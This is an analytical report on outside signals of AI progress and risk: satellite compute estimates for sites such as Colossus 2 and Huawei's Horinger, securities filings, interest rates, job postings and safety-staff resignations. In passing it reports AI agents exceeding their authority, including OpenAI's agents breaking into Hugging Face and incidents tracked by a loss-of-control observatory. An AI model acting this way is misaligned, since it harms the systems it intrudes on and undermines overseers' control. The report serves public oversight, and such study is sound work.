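IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the fans also remove from lighting and power supplies. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers, and Epoch sets it at 1.14. When Epoch has no data sheet for a server, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for the server and IT overheads, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs about 1,740 watts of IT power.

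Epoch expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. One H100 can perform about 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use.

Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model of cooling capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

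Few cases are this neat. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare, the model's figure was 77% to 118% of that estimate, but Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The analysts can also misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

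The third step often requires guessing which chips are in the data centre. Epoch estimates which chips each company has been buying and assumes they are in use about three months after they are sold. A wrong guess matters because Nvidia's newer B200 chip has about 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100.

### A worked example: Colossus 2

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is a good test of what outsiders can observe because SpaceX described it in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches each stage in that filing to satellite images.

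| Stage | AI processors in the filing | "Compute power" in the filing | When Epoch thinks it was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 | about 210 MW | October 2025 |
| Second cluster | 110,000 | 220 MW | April 2026 |
| Next expansion | at least 220,000 | over 400 MW | June 2026 |
| Total | about 440,000 | about 830 MW | |

Epoch took SpaceX's figure of 830 megawatts of "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers alone. Multiplying it by an IT overhead factor of 1.14 gives 946 megawatts of IT power. Each processor can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, so 440,000 of them can perform 2.2 × 10^21. That is equivalent to about 1.112 million H100s, which can each perform 1.979 × 10^15. If SpaceX meant the power of all the IT equipment, IT power would be 830 megawatts, or 12% lower, but the chip count and computing power would stay the same.

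The third stage was only a plan in the filing, so Epoch used images to check whether it had happened. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900. Both are below 946 megawatts, but close enough that Epoch concluded the expansion had finished on time.

Without the filing, the estimate would have been much less certain. An analyst who started from 850 megawatts of cooling and assumed the same mix of chips would get about 1 million H100-equivalents. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site's capacity could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4 million. That is accurate enough to recognise one of the world's largest data centres, but not to tell which of two similar sites is bigger.

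Images can also show that a company is exaggerating. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's researchers could find only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site then grew, and Epoch later listed it at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which was close. It also predicted that the site's total power, including cooling, would pass one gigawatt in February, which was up to four months too early. Epoch's timeline puts the site's IT power at 490 megawatts in early April, or about 690 megawatts in total at Epoch's usual ratio for such sites. The site passed one gigawatt by mid-June.

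### How much of the world's compute is visible

Epoch estimates its coverage by comparing the computing power at the sites it tracks with the total delivered worldwide.

| Date | Sites tracked | Estimated share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | about 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 in a recent listing | 46% (likely range 30–79%) |

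The July figure comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which counts some sites that are still under construction. Coverage tripled in just over a year mainly because Epoch added many more sites. The rise from 44% to 46% means little, because the uncertainty in the latest estimate is far larger than two percentage points.

Most of that uncertainty concerns the worldwide total. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI estimates this total from chip sales, using sources such as chipmakers' earnings reports and other company disclosures. Epoch is least confident about Trainium, the chip Amazon designs for its own data centres, because there is less outside analysis to draw on. Still, the sales figures are a useful check on the satellite evidence. Analysts can know roughly how many chips exist without knowing where they all are, and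 a growing gap between the chips sold and the chips found would be a reason to search harder.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they could be due to chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity grew faster because newer chips have improved at running models by more than their peak number of operations suggests, so anyone who tracks only H100-equivalents will underestimate how many agents the hardware can support. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of a scarce type of memory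 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. They estimate that two years' output could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

This capacity limits how many agents can run but doesn't measure how many do, so it can't be used to work out how often agents misbehave from the number of reports. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity grows about 1.7-fold in four months, roughly the time between the first and last periods of the Loss of Control Observatory's study. Reported incidents grew 4.9-fold between those periods, but agent use could also have grown much faster than capacity, because companies can move chips from training or ordinary chatbots to agents.

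The largest sites have also grown faster than AI compute as a whole. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to over a million. A separate analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that the record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year). Better chips account for most of the difference, so an observer who followed only power permits would miss part of the growth.

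### Watching China from orbit

Epoch has fewer permits and company statements to work with in China, where US export controls restrict which chips companies can buy. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. In the other two, Cottier and Bye found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Satellite images suggested that three of these buildings were operating. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" around the fans indicated that they were turning, since a satellite records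 different colours at slightly different moments. For the fourth building, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government notice about its completion and gives December as the expected start date.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the operating buildings at Horinger hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7% of the original estimate for Colossus 2, or about 5.5% of Epoch's later figure. Even the top of the range is only 13% of the original estimate, so Horinger would be much smaller than Colossus 2 anywhere in that range.

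Epoch's estimate of Horinger's computing power depends on two assumptions that satellites cannot check. The first is that 76% of the site's capacity is in use, which is the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. The second is that the racks contain Huawei's Ascend chips, which need much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. On these assumptions, Horinger uses 170 megawatts of IT power, 18% of Colossus 2's 946, but has only 7% of its computing power. With the Nvidia chips found in Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would give Horinger about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the estimate.

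This possibility matters for other Chinese sites, since some chips enter the country illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Those figures come from a database of chip imports, which could miss smuggled chips.

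Comparing only the largest sites also leaves out the rest of each country's compute. China could have many medium-sized sites, and Cottier and Bye name two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The study is stronger evidence that analysts can find and monitor a large Chinese site than that they know China's total compute.

### What compute predicts

Data centres give earlier warning than most public signals. Among the sites Epoch tracked in November 2025, reaching one gigawatt of total power took between 1 and 3.6 years. Builders began clearing land at Colossus 2 in February 2025, eight months before its first cluster was ready and 16 months before the site reached 946 megawatts. Meta's Hyperion site was already in Epoch's timeline in December 2024. Epoch expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about three years later, which is long enough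 for a legislature to pass a law.

Data centres are a sign of the potential scale of AI development. More computing power lets a company train larger models, run more experiments or serve more users, and Epoch's definition of an AI data centre covers all three uses. Epoch estimated in late 2025 that the largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It forecasts that only a few sites will reach that size by early 2028, which gives outsiders a short list of places to watch. But a company could spread a training run over several sites, or use a huge site to serve chatbot users. The cooling fans would look much the same from above whether a site was training models or serving users.

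A data centre can change users while the building stays the same. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the compute at Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, and the images can't show how they divide it. Figures for total compute don't show who uses it either. Epoch AI found that the top AI companies don't use most of the world's AI compute, and that smaller developers, image generators and recommendation systems account for some of the rest. The total could therefore rise quickly without the most capable models getting more of it. Outsiders would learn more from how each company divides its compute between training, research and customers, but that information is mostly private.

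Outsiders also cannot see changes in algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, a site of the same size can do twice as much without any change in satellite images or permits. Growth in computing power can be a sign that a jump in ability is possible, but a jump can also come without new buildings.

Chip counts are even weaker evidence of danger, because the same servers could run a model that writes exploits for criminals or one that finds the flaws first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* summarises polls from June and September 2026 and reports no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although the supply of AI chips was growing quickly. Three months is a short period, and such a poll would miss an attack on a single power company. But the result illustrates why H100-equivalents shouldn't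 be treated as a direct measure of risk.

Data on the size of data centres are more useful for deciding when and where to look than for identifying reckless companies, because treating every gigawatt site as a warning sign would flag most of the leading companies, careful or not. For example, a government could require a new safety assessment before a company first uses a much larger cluster, and satellite images would show roughly when the assessment was due.

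### Hiding a data centre

Developers often buy land through companies with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. In 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved tax breaks for a data centre proposed by a company called Sharka. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the city did not reveal Google's ownership of Sharka until two months after the approval. The secrecy kept residents from learning who the developer was while they could still object, but it could not hide a large building for years. Epoch now tracks a Google site in Midlothian.

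The tenant's identity can stay secret much longer. Epoch expects a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data centre company QTS, to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, which would make it the largest in the world. Epoch's table lists no owner or user for the chips. Contracts between AI companies and the cloud companies that rent them compute are often confidential, so the public could watch a site of this size being built without knowing whose models it will run.

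Spreading chips across many small sites is a better way to avoid notice. Epoch says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Nineteen 50-megawatt sites would match Colossus 2's 946 megawatts, and some could be inside existing buildings. Training one very large model this way would be harder, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. Running millions of separate agents would be less of a problem, because they don't need to be in the same place. Satellite images are therefore more useful for finding sites for the largest training runs than for measuring how widely companies deploy the resulting models.

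The method is also harder to apply to some large buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that some cooling machines and substations are indoors, especially in hot countries. Permits for a single site can also be filed in more than one place. The gas turbines that power Colossus 2 stand just across the state border in Mississippi, so someone who searched only Tennessee's records would not find them.

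A gigawatt site is very hard to conceal. It uses as much electricity as a large power station produces and must get rid of the resulting heat. It also needs power lines or turbines, a great deal of land and thousands of deliveries. Epoch expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Hiding a site completely would also mean keeping builders, suppliers, neighbours and the electricity company quiet for years.

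Experts disagree about how much satellite images can establish. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI and compute, argued in 2024 that it was difficult to work out the number, type or power use of chips from these images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see chips, but argues that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The two examples above support both views. At Colossus 2, the images confirmed an expansion that the company had described in advance. At Horinger, where no such description existed, the power estimate came from the images but the chip type was assumed. If a future international agreement limited compute, inspectors could use satellite images to decide which buildings to visit, but they would still have to go inside.

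### Capital spending and securities filings

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking equalled 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, about twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch projected that in the third quarter of the year, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses generate. Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings.

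AI developers' own spending has grown even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than 20 times what it spent in all of 2023. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Spending on chips and data centres is better evidence of a company's expectations than a speech about superintelligence, because a company that is wrong loses the money. It also comes early, since companies must order chips and buy land before they can use them. But companies may expect only a profitable chatbot business, or fear losing customers to a rival that builds more. They also overspend in bubbles. A rise in capital spending can therefore support a forecast that larger systems are coming, but it is little evidence of whether they will be safe. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because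 it could reflect expensive credit, more efficient models or disappointing sales.

Securities filings are costly signals for a different reason. US law lets investors sue over a materially false statement in the registration document for a share sale (such as an S-1), and the company generally can't escape liability by showing that the mistake was honest. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, so they have reason to check it. A company that invents a figure in a social media post may suffer only embarrassment. This difference helps explain why Epoch could base its estimate for Colossus 2 on SpaceX's S-1, when Musk's announcement of one gigawatt had failed a simple check against the cooling equipment.

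The same liability makes filings cautious and selective. SpaceX used words such as "approximately" and "at least", which leave room for error. Companies must disclose what matters to investors, which can differ from what matters to the public. If an agent broke into a small charity's database, the break-in might be a serious warning about loss of control but have no noticeable effect on a large company's profits. Companies that don't sell shares to the public usually don't have to publish such filings.

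Listed companies in the United States must also describe the main risks to their business. These statements are much weaker evidence than figures for chips or spending, because a company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but rarely for including an unlikely one. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything that could go wrong. A warning that AI "could cause harm" may be there only because a competitor's filing had a similar one, so counting such warnings would produce many false alarms.

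A change in wording is more informative, especially from "could happen" to "has happened". A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows why companies have to take that difference seriously. In 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network Google+, but Alphabet's next quarterly reports said there had been no material changes to its listed risks. In 2021, a US appeals court allowed investors to sue, reasoning that warning of a possible problem can mislead when the company knows it has already occurred. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that warned its agents "might" act without permission when it already knew of serious cases. Outsiders could compare each new filing with the previous one and ask about any risk whose description had changed.

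### What interest rates might reveal

If investors came to expect that AI would soon transform or destroy the world, bond prices might show it before any company admitted it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, because extra money will be worth less to them then. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that date. Both groups would want to spend more and lend less, so borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation).

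A simple version of the standard formula is:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*²

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption. *γ* describes how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and *σ* measures uncertainty about growth, which makes people save more as a precaution. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, expected growth is 2% and there is no uncertainty or risk of extinction. The real rate is then 3%. If expected growth jumped to 10%, the rate would rise to 11%. If growth stayed at 2% but people expected a 5% chance of extinction every year, the rate would rise to 8%.

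Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the growth part of this argument with data from many countries, where higher expected growth tends to go with higher long-term real interest rates. The extinction part rests on theory because no comparable data exist. They conclude that long-term real rates could help track when investors expect transformative AI, and that high rates should appear before it arrives.

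The signal would be strong only if investors were fairly sure. Suppose a bond makes one payment in 30 years, and there is a 10% chance that the payment will be worthless to its owner by then because everyone is dead or extremely rich. The payment keeps its normal value in the other 90% of cases, so the bond's price today should fall by at most about 10%. That would raise its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. In general, a probability *q* of such an outcome within *T* years raises the yield by at most −ln(1 − *q*)/*T*.

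| Chance of extinction or extreme wealth within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

Ordinary news about inflation or government debt can move long-term rates by a third of a percentage point within weeks. Low real rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors don't confidently expect an upheaval soon, but they don't show that investors dismiss a 10% chance of catastrophe, which most governments would treat as an emergency.

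In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found large movements, mainly in long-term bonds. On average, yields fell and stayed lower for weeks across ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds.

Someone who thought each release brought transformative AI closer would have expected yields to rise. The fall in yields doesn't refute the formula, because nobody observed what investors believed. Andrews and Farboodi used a similar model to infer those beliefs from the yields. They concluded that investors had lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or had come to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an economy without scarcity, as less likely. Changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the fall. Investors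 may have expected even more from the new models and been disappointed.

The releases may also not have caused the movements. Few major models came out in those two years, and over several weeks bond prices also respond to central banks, elections and economic data. Investors may have learned about a model's abilities before its release, so the study may have missed the early part of their reaction. The sample also ends before the more capable agents of 2026 came out.

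A more basic objection is that investors may have little reason to act on such beliefs. Traders who correctly predict extinction won't be alive to profit from it. They could borrow now and spend the money beforehand, but few people can get large 30-year loans for personal spending, and a fund manager who bet on catastrophe might lose clients long before being proved right. If only a minority of investors expect an upheaval, they may not have enough money to move a market as large as US government debt.

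In theory, AI could also push interest rates down. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more. Savings could also grow if most of the gains go to a few very rich owners of AI companies who save a large part of their income. And if AI led to treatments that greatly extended life, people might want more money in the future.

A rise in real interest rates would be hard to interpret as well. Rates would rise whether investors expected AI to cause extinction or abundance, so a government couldn't tell from the rate alone whether to prepare for a disaster or a boom. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can also raise rates by competing with other borrowers, even if no investor expects AI to change much.

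## Job postings and staff departures

AI companies advertise many of their jobs on their own websites, and some of the people who leave explain their reasons in public. Anyone can follow both for free. Job postings can show what a company plans to do, because it needs staff to design chips or test for biological weapons risks.

### What Epoch AI counted

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, Epoch AI, 2026) analysed job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs, which the paper calls "go-to-market" roles, had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

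| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Of these, technical staff who help customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

The study gives no earlier figures for research, so it doesn't establish that research's share fell.

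Other counts differ widely. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, put sales at about 40% of roles at both companies, but its sales category included marketing and partnerships. Its author used an AI coding tool to sort the listings. Another newsletter article, *Anthropic and OpenAI are Hiring GTM Roles More Than Anything Else*, put sales at about 20% of Anthropic's roles. The counts were taken on different dates and used different definitions.

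Even the number of vacancies is uncertain. Denain and Hutcheson found 21 chip-related roles at OpenAI and gave their share as 3%, which implies about 700 open roles. gentic.news' *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) listed 64 at OpenAI in May, and Rocketlist's *The AI Hiring Index* (2026) listed 952 in July. The last two figures differ fifteenfold, more likely because one tracker missed most of the listings than because OpenAI's recruitment grew that much in two months.

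Measuring a trend in job postings requires the same definition and source throughout. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, does this for the whole United States. CSET's researchers trained software to recognise jobs that involve building AI systems, then ran it on postings from January 2010 to February 2026.

### What the advertisements revealed

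Job advertisements are most informative about new projects. Denain and Hutcheson found 15 roles at OpenAI for a consumer device. One was for a camera engineer, another involved running AI models on the device, and a third mentioned a custom chip. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was building a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. OpenAI also had seven robotics roles, several of them about training robots in simulation. Google DeepMind had nine robotics roles, which suggested that it was working on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

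The advertisements also showed which resources each company was short of. Anthropic listed no chip design jobs, but it was hiring engineers to oversee data centres that other firms would build and three lawyers to negotiate data centre contracts.

The listings most relevant to loss of control concerned training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Anthropic was recruiting for several teams that build them, including one that creates highly realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to train models with simulators and self-play, in which a model practises against itself. These advertisements are early evidence that both companies wanted agents that could work for longer without help, but they don't show how close either company was to succeeding.

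The number of vacancies also doesn't show how many people a team has or will hire. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing might lead to ten hires or none. Companies also add staff to teams without advertising, by moving existing employees, buying whole start-ups and approaching candidates privately, and they give some work to contractors. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data, while its rivals mostly outsource such work or recruit for it less visibly.

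### How research can grow while its share falls

Suppose a company has 200 job listings, of which 40 (20%) are in research. A year later it has 500, of which 60 (12%) are in research. Research's share has fallen by eight percentage points, but the number of research listings has risen by half. If each research listing led to one hire in the first year and two in the second, the company hired 40 researchers and then 120.

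According to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), engineering's share of tech hiring rose even though engineering hiring stayed slightly below its 2019 pace, because companies cut other kinds of hiring faster.

OpenAI's 7% is therefore compatible with a fast-growing research department. The company reportedly planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026. If 7% of the 3,500 extra jobs went to researchers, OpenAI would gain about 245 researchers.

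### Patterns that might signal danger

If a company's research output kept growing while its number of researchers did not, AI systems might be doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues therefore suggested that outsiders could track the number of AI researchers. *Three AI Labs* found only seven research postings across OpenAI's ten named research teams. It gives three possible explanations: the teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting privately, or it had moved on from research to selling products. Automation would be a fourth explanation. But Denain and Hutcheson's figure of 7% of about 700 roles comes to roughly 50 research vacancies, so the apparent shortage may depend on how vacancies are counted. Bigger computers and better tools could also raise research output without replacing anyone.

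An AI company's total vacancies are unlikely to show whether AI has reduced its need for some staff. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) used a database of advertisements from more than 65,000 sources and found no sign that US firms or industries that had adopted AI were posting fewer jobs up to November 2025. They also warned that hiring in some occupations could hide losses in others. An AI company could likewise need fewer junior researchers while advertising for more salespeople.

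Job postings for specialists in biological or cyber threats might mean that a company has found its models becoming dangerous. In December 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, and wrote that its models were beginning to find critical software vulnerabilities. Less than seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The announcement was a useful early warning, but more because of what Altman wrote about the models than because of the vacancy. Companies also hire such specialists because their own safety rules require tests, and a careful company may hire more of them than a reckless one. Job titles can also mislead, as the national security roles that Denain and Hutcheson found, one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, were in sales.

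Safety jobs that stay unfilled could mean that a company is neglecting safety or that experts don't want to work there. The company may also be selective, or keep one advertisement up permanently to collect applications. Having no safety vacancies is just as ambiguous. *Three AI Labs* reported that OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly hiring, and linked this to the closure of two safety teams in 2024, but a fully staffed team would also have no vacancies.

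Estimates of current staff would be more useful but are rough. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Any such figure depends on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who blocks requests for malware might count under a broad definition but not under one limited to research on controlling future systems.

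### A careers page is easy to change

A job advertisement is much weaker evidence than a finished building or a securities filing because it costs almost nothing to publish or remove. A company that wanted to look careful could advertise ten safety jobs and fill none of them. A company could also hide a project by using vague job titles or having recruiters approach people privately.

The details of a job advertisement are more trustworthy than the number of advertisements, because a company that needs a camera engineer has to say so to attract one. Observers can also save copies of careers pages every week to learn when each listing appeared and disappeared, but the copies won't show whether the company filled the job or cancelled it.

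### The resignation that reached 169 million views

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race.

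MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Some current Anthropic staff did respond publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

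Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, and that Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. President Trump said "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen.

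Company leaders rarely agree with someone who has just resigned in protest, but their agreement doesn't prove Coxon right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says that such vague warnings are impossible to validate and that critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Hubinger's figure was not evidence of a recent discovery inside Anthropic either. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was already a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure was more alarming because it had a ten-year limit and the survey's did not.

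Coxon's motives are easier to judge. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Resigning therefore cost him those shares, although he still held shares in OpenAI. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right.

Employees can also speak out without leaving. In July, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. So many signatures are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been, since Amodei signed too.

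The size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of anything. Jan Leike's similar warning, when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, compared with Coxon's 169 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres by the time of Coxon's warning. It also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

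The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is about the same resignation, so it is not a second warning.

### What quotation leaves out

Coxon told Mills in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process". His claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly was therefore a judgement about the race and where it was heading. Readers who saw only his posts could easily have thought he had seen the company compromise safety.

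In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team with a letter that became known for the words "the world is in peril". In the next sentence, Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises, The American Bazaar reported. Sharma also wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions, but PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* notes that he praised Anthropic too. The letter was weak evidence of any particular failure at Anthropic.

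News outlets also misattribute claims. TMZ's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says A.I. Companies Need to Slow Down* (2026) attributed the 10% estimate to a former employee, but it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. This error might lead readers to dismiss the figure as a former employee's complaint.

### Agreements that keep people quiet

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Employees across the industry must still protect trade secrets, and the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't cover disclosures to journalists. These restrictions may be one reason public resignations are often about a company's culture and seldom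 about a particular test result.

Someone who leaves quietly may have serious concerns or none. Fortune (2024) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, why so many of the company's safety staff had left. He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

### Whether the warnings came true

Leike complained in 2024 that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's 2026 account of the Hugging Face attack, in which staff saw an alert but let the tests continue, fits that description. But it is weak confirmation, because the attack came more than two years later and almost any safety failure would have fitted such a general complaint.

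Coxon's resignation came after the summer's break-ins, so it was not an early warning of them. Investigators can check his forecast about oversight by looking for skipped reviews when they examine later incidents. Zoe Hitzig gave a more specific warning when she left OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that advertising based on people's private conversations with ChatGPT could be used to manipulate them, BBC News reported. Testing that claim would require data on how the advertisements affect users, and OpenAI holds most of that data.

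Three departures from xAI were the closest thing to a successful prediction, although the people leaving gave no reasons. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* reports that the company's head of product safety and two other leaders of safety-related work announced their departures in the weeks before a scandal over sexualised images. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok were soon producing about 6,700 such images an hour. The OECD's entry *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) reports a total of over a million, some of them involving minors.

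By mid-February 2026, six of xAI's 12 founders had left, and explanations came only afterwards. One of the six, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. Fortune (2026) reported that he thanked Musk in his farewell post, which contained no warning. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to help the company work faster. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

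The timing at xAI could still be a coincidence, since people leave large companies all the time. If one in ten of OpenAI's 4,500 employees left each year, about 450 people would leave, or more than one a day, and a journalist looking back from any scandal would find several departures just before it. Three safety leaders leaving one company within weeks is much rarer. A public list of who holds such jobs would have made the xAI departures stand out before the scandal. That would have given people a reason to ask questions, but they still would not have known what was about to go wrong.

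## What model releases and delays reveal

A company that holds back a finished model gives up income, so a delay can be stronger evidence that the company is worried than a job posting for safety staff. Outsiders can also see who is allowed to use a new model and which requests it refuses. They can read its system card, where the developer describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

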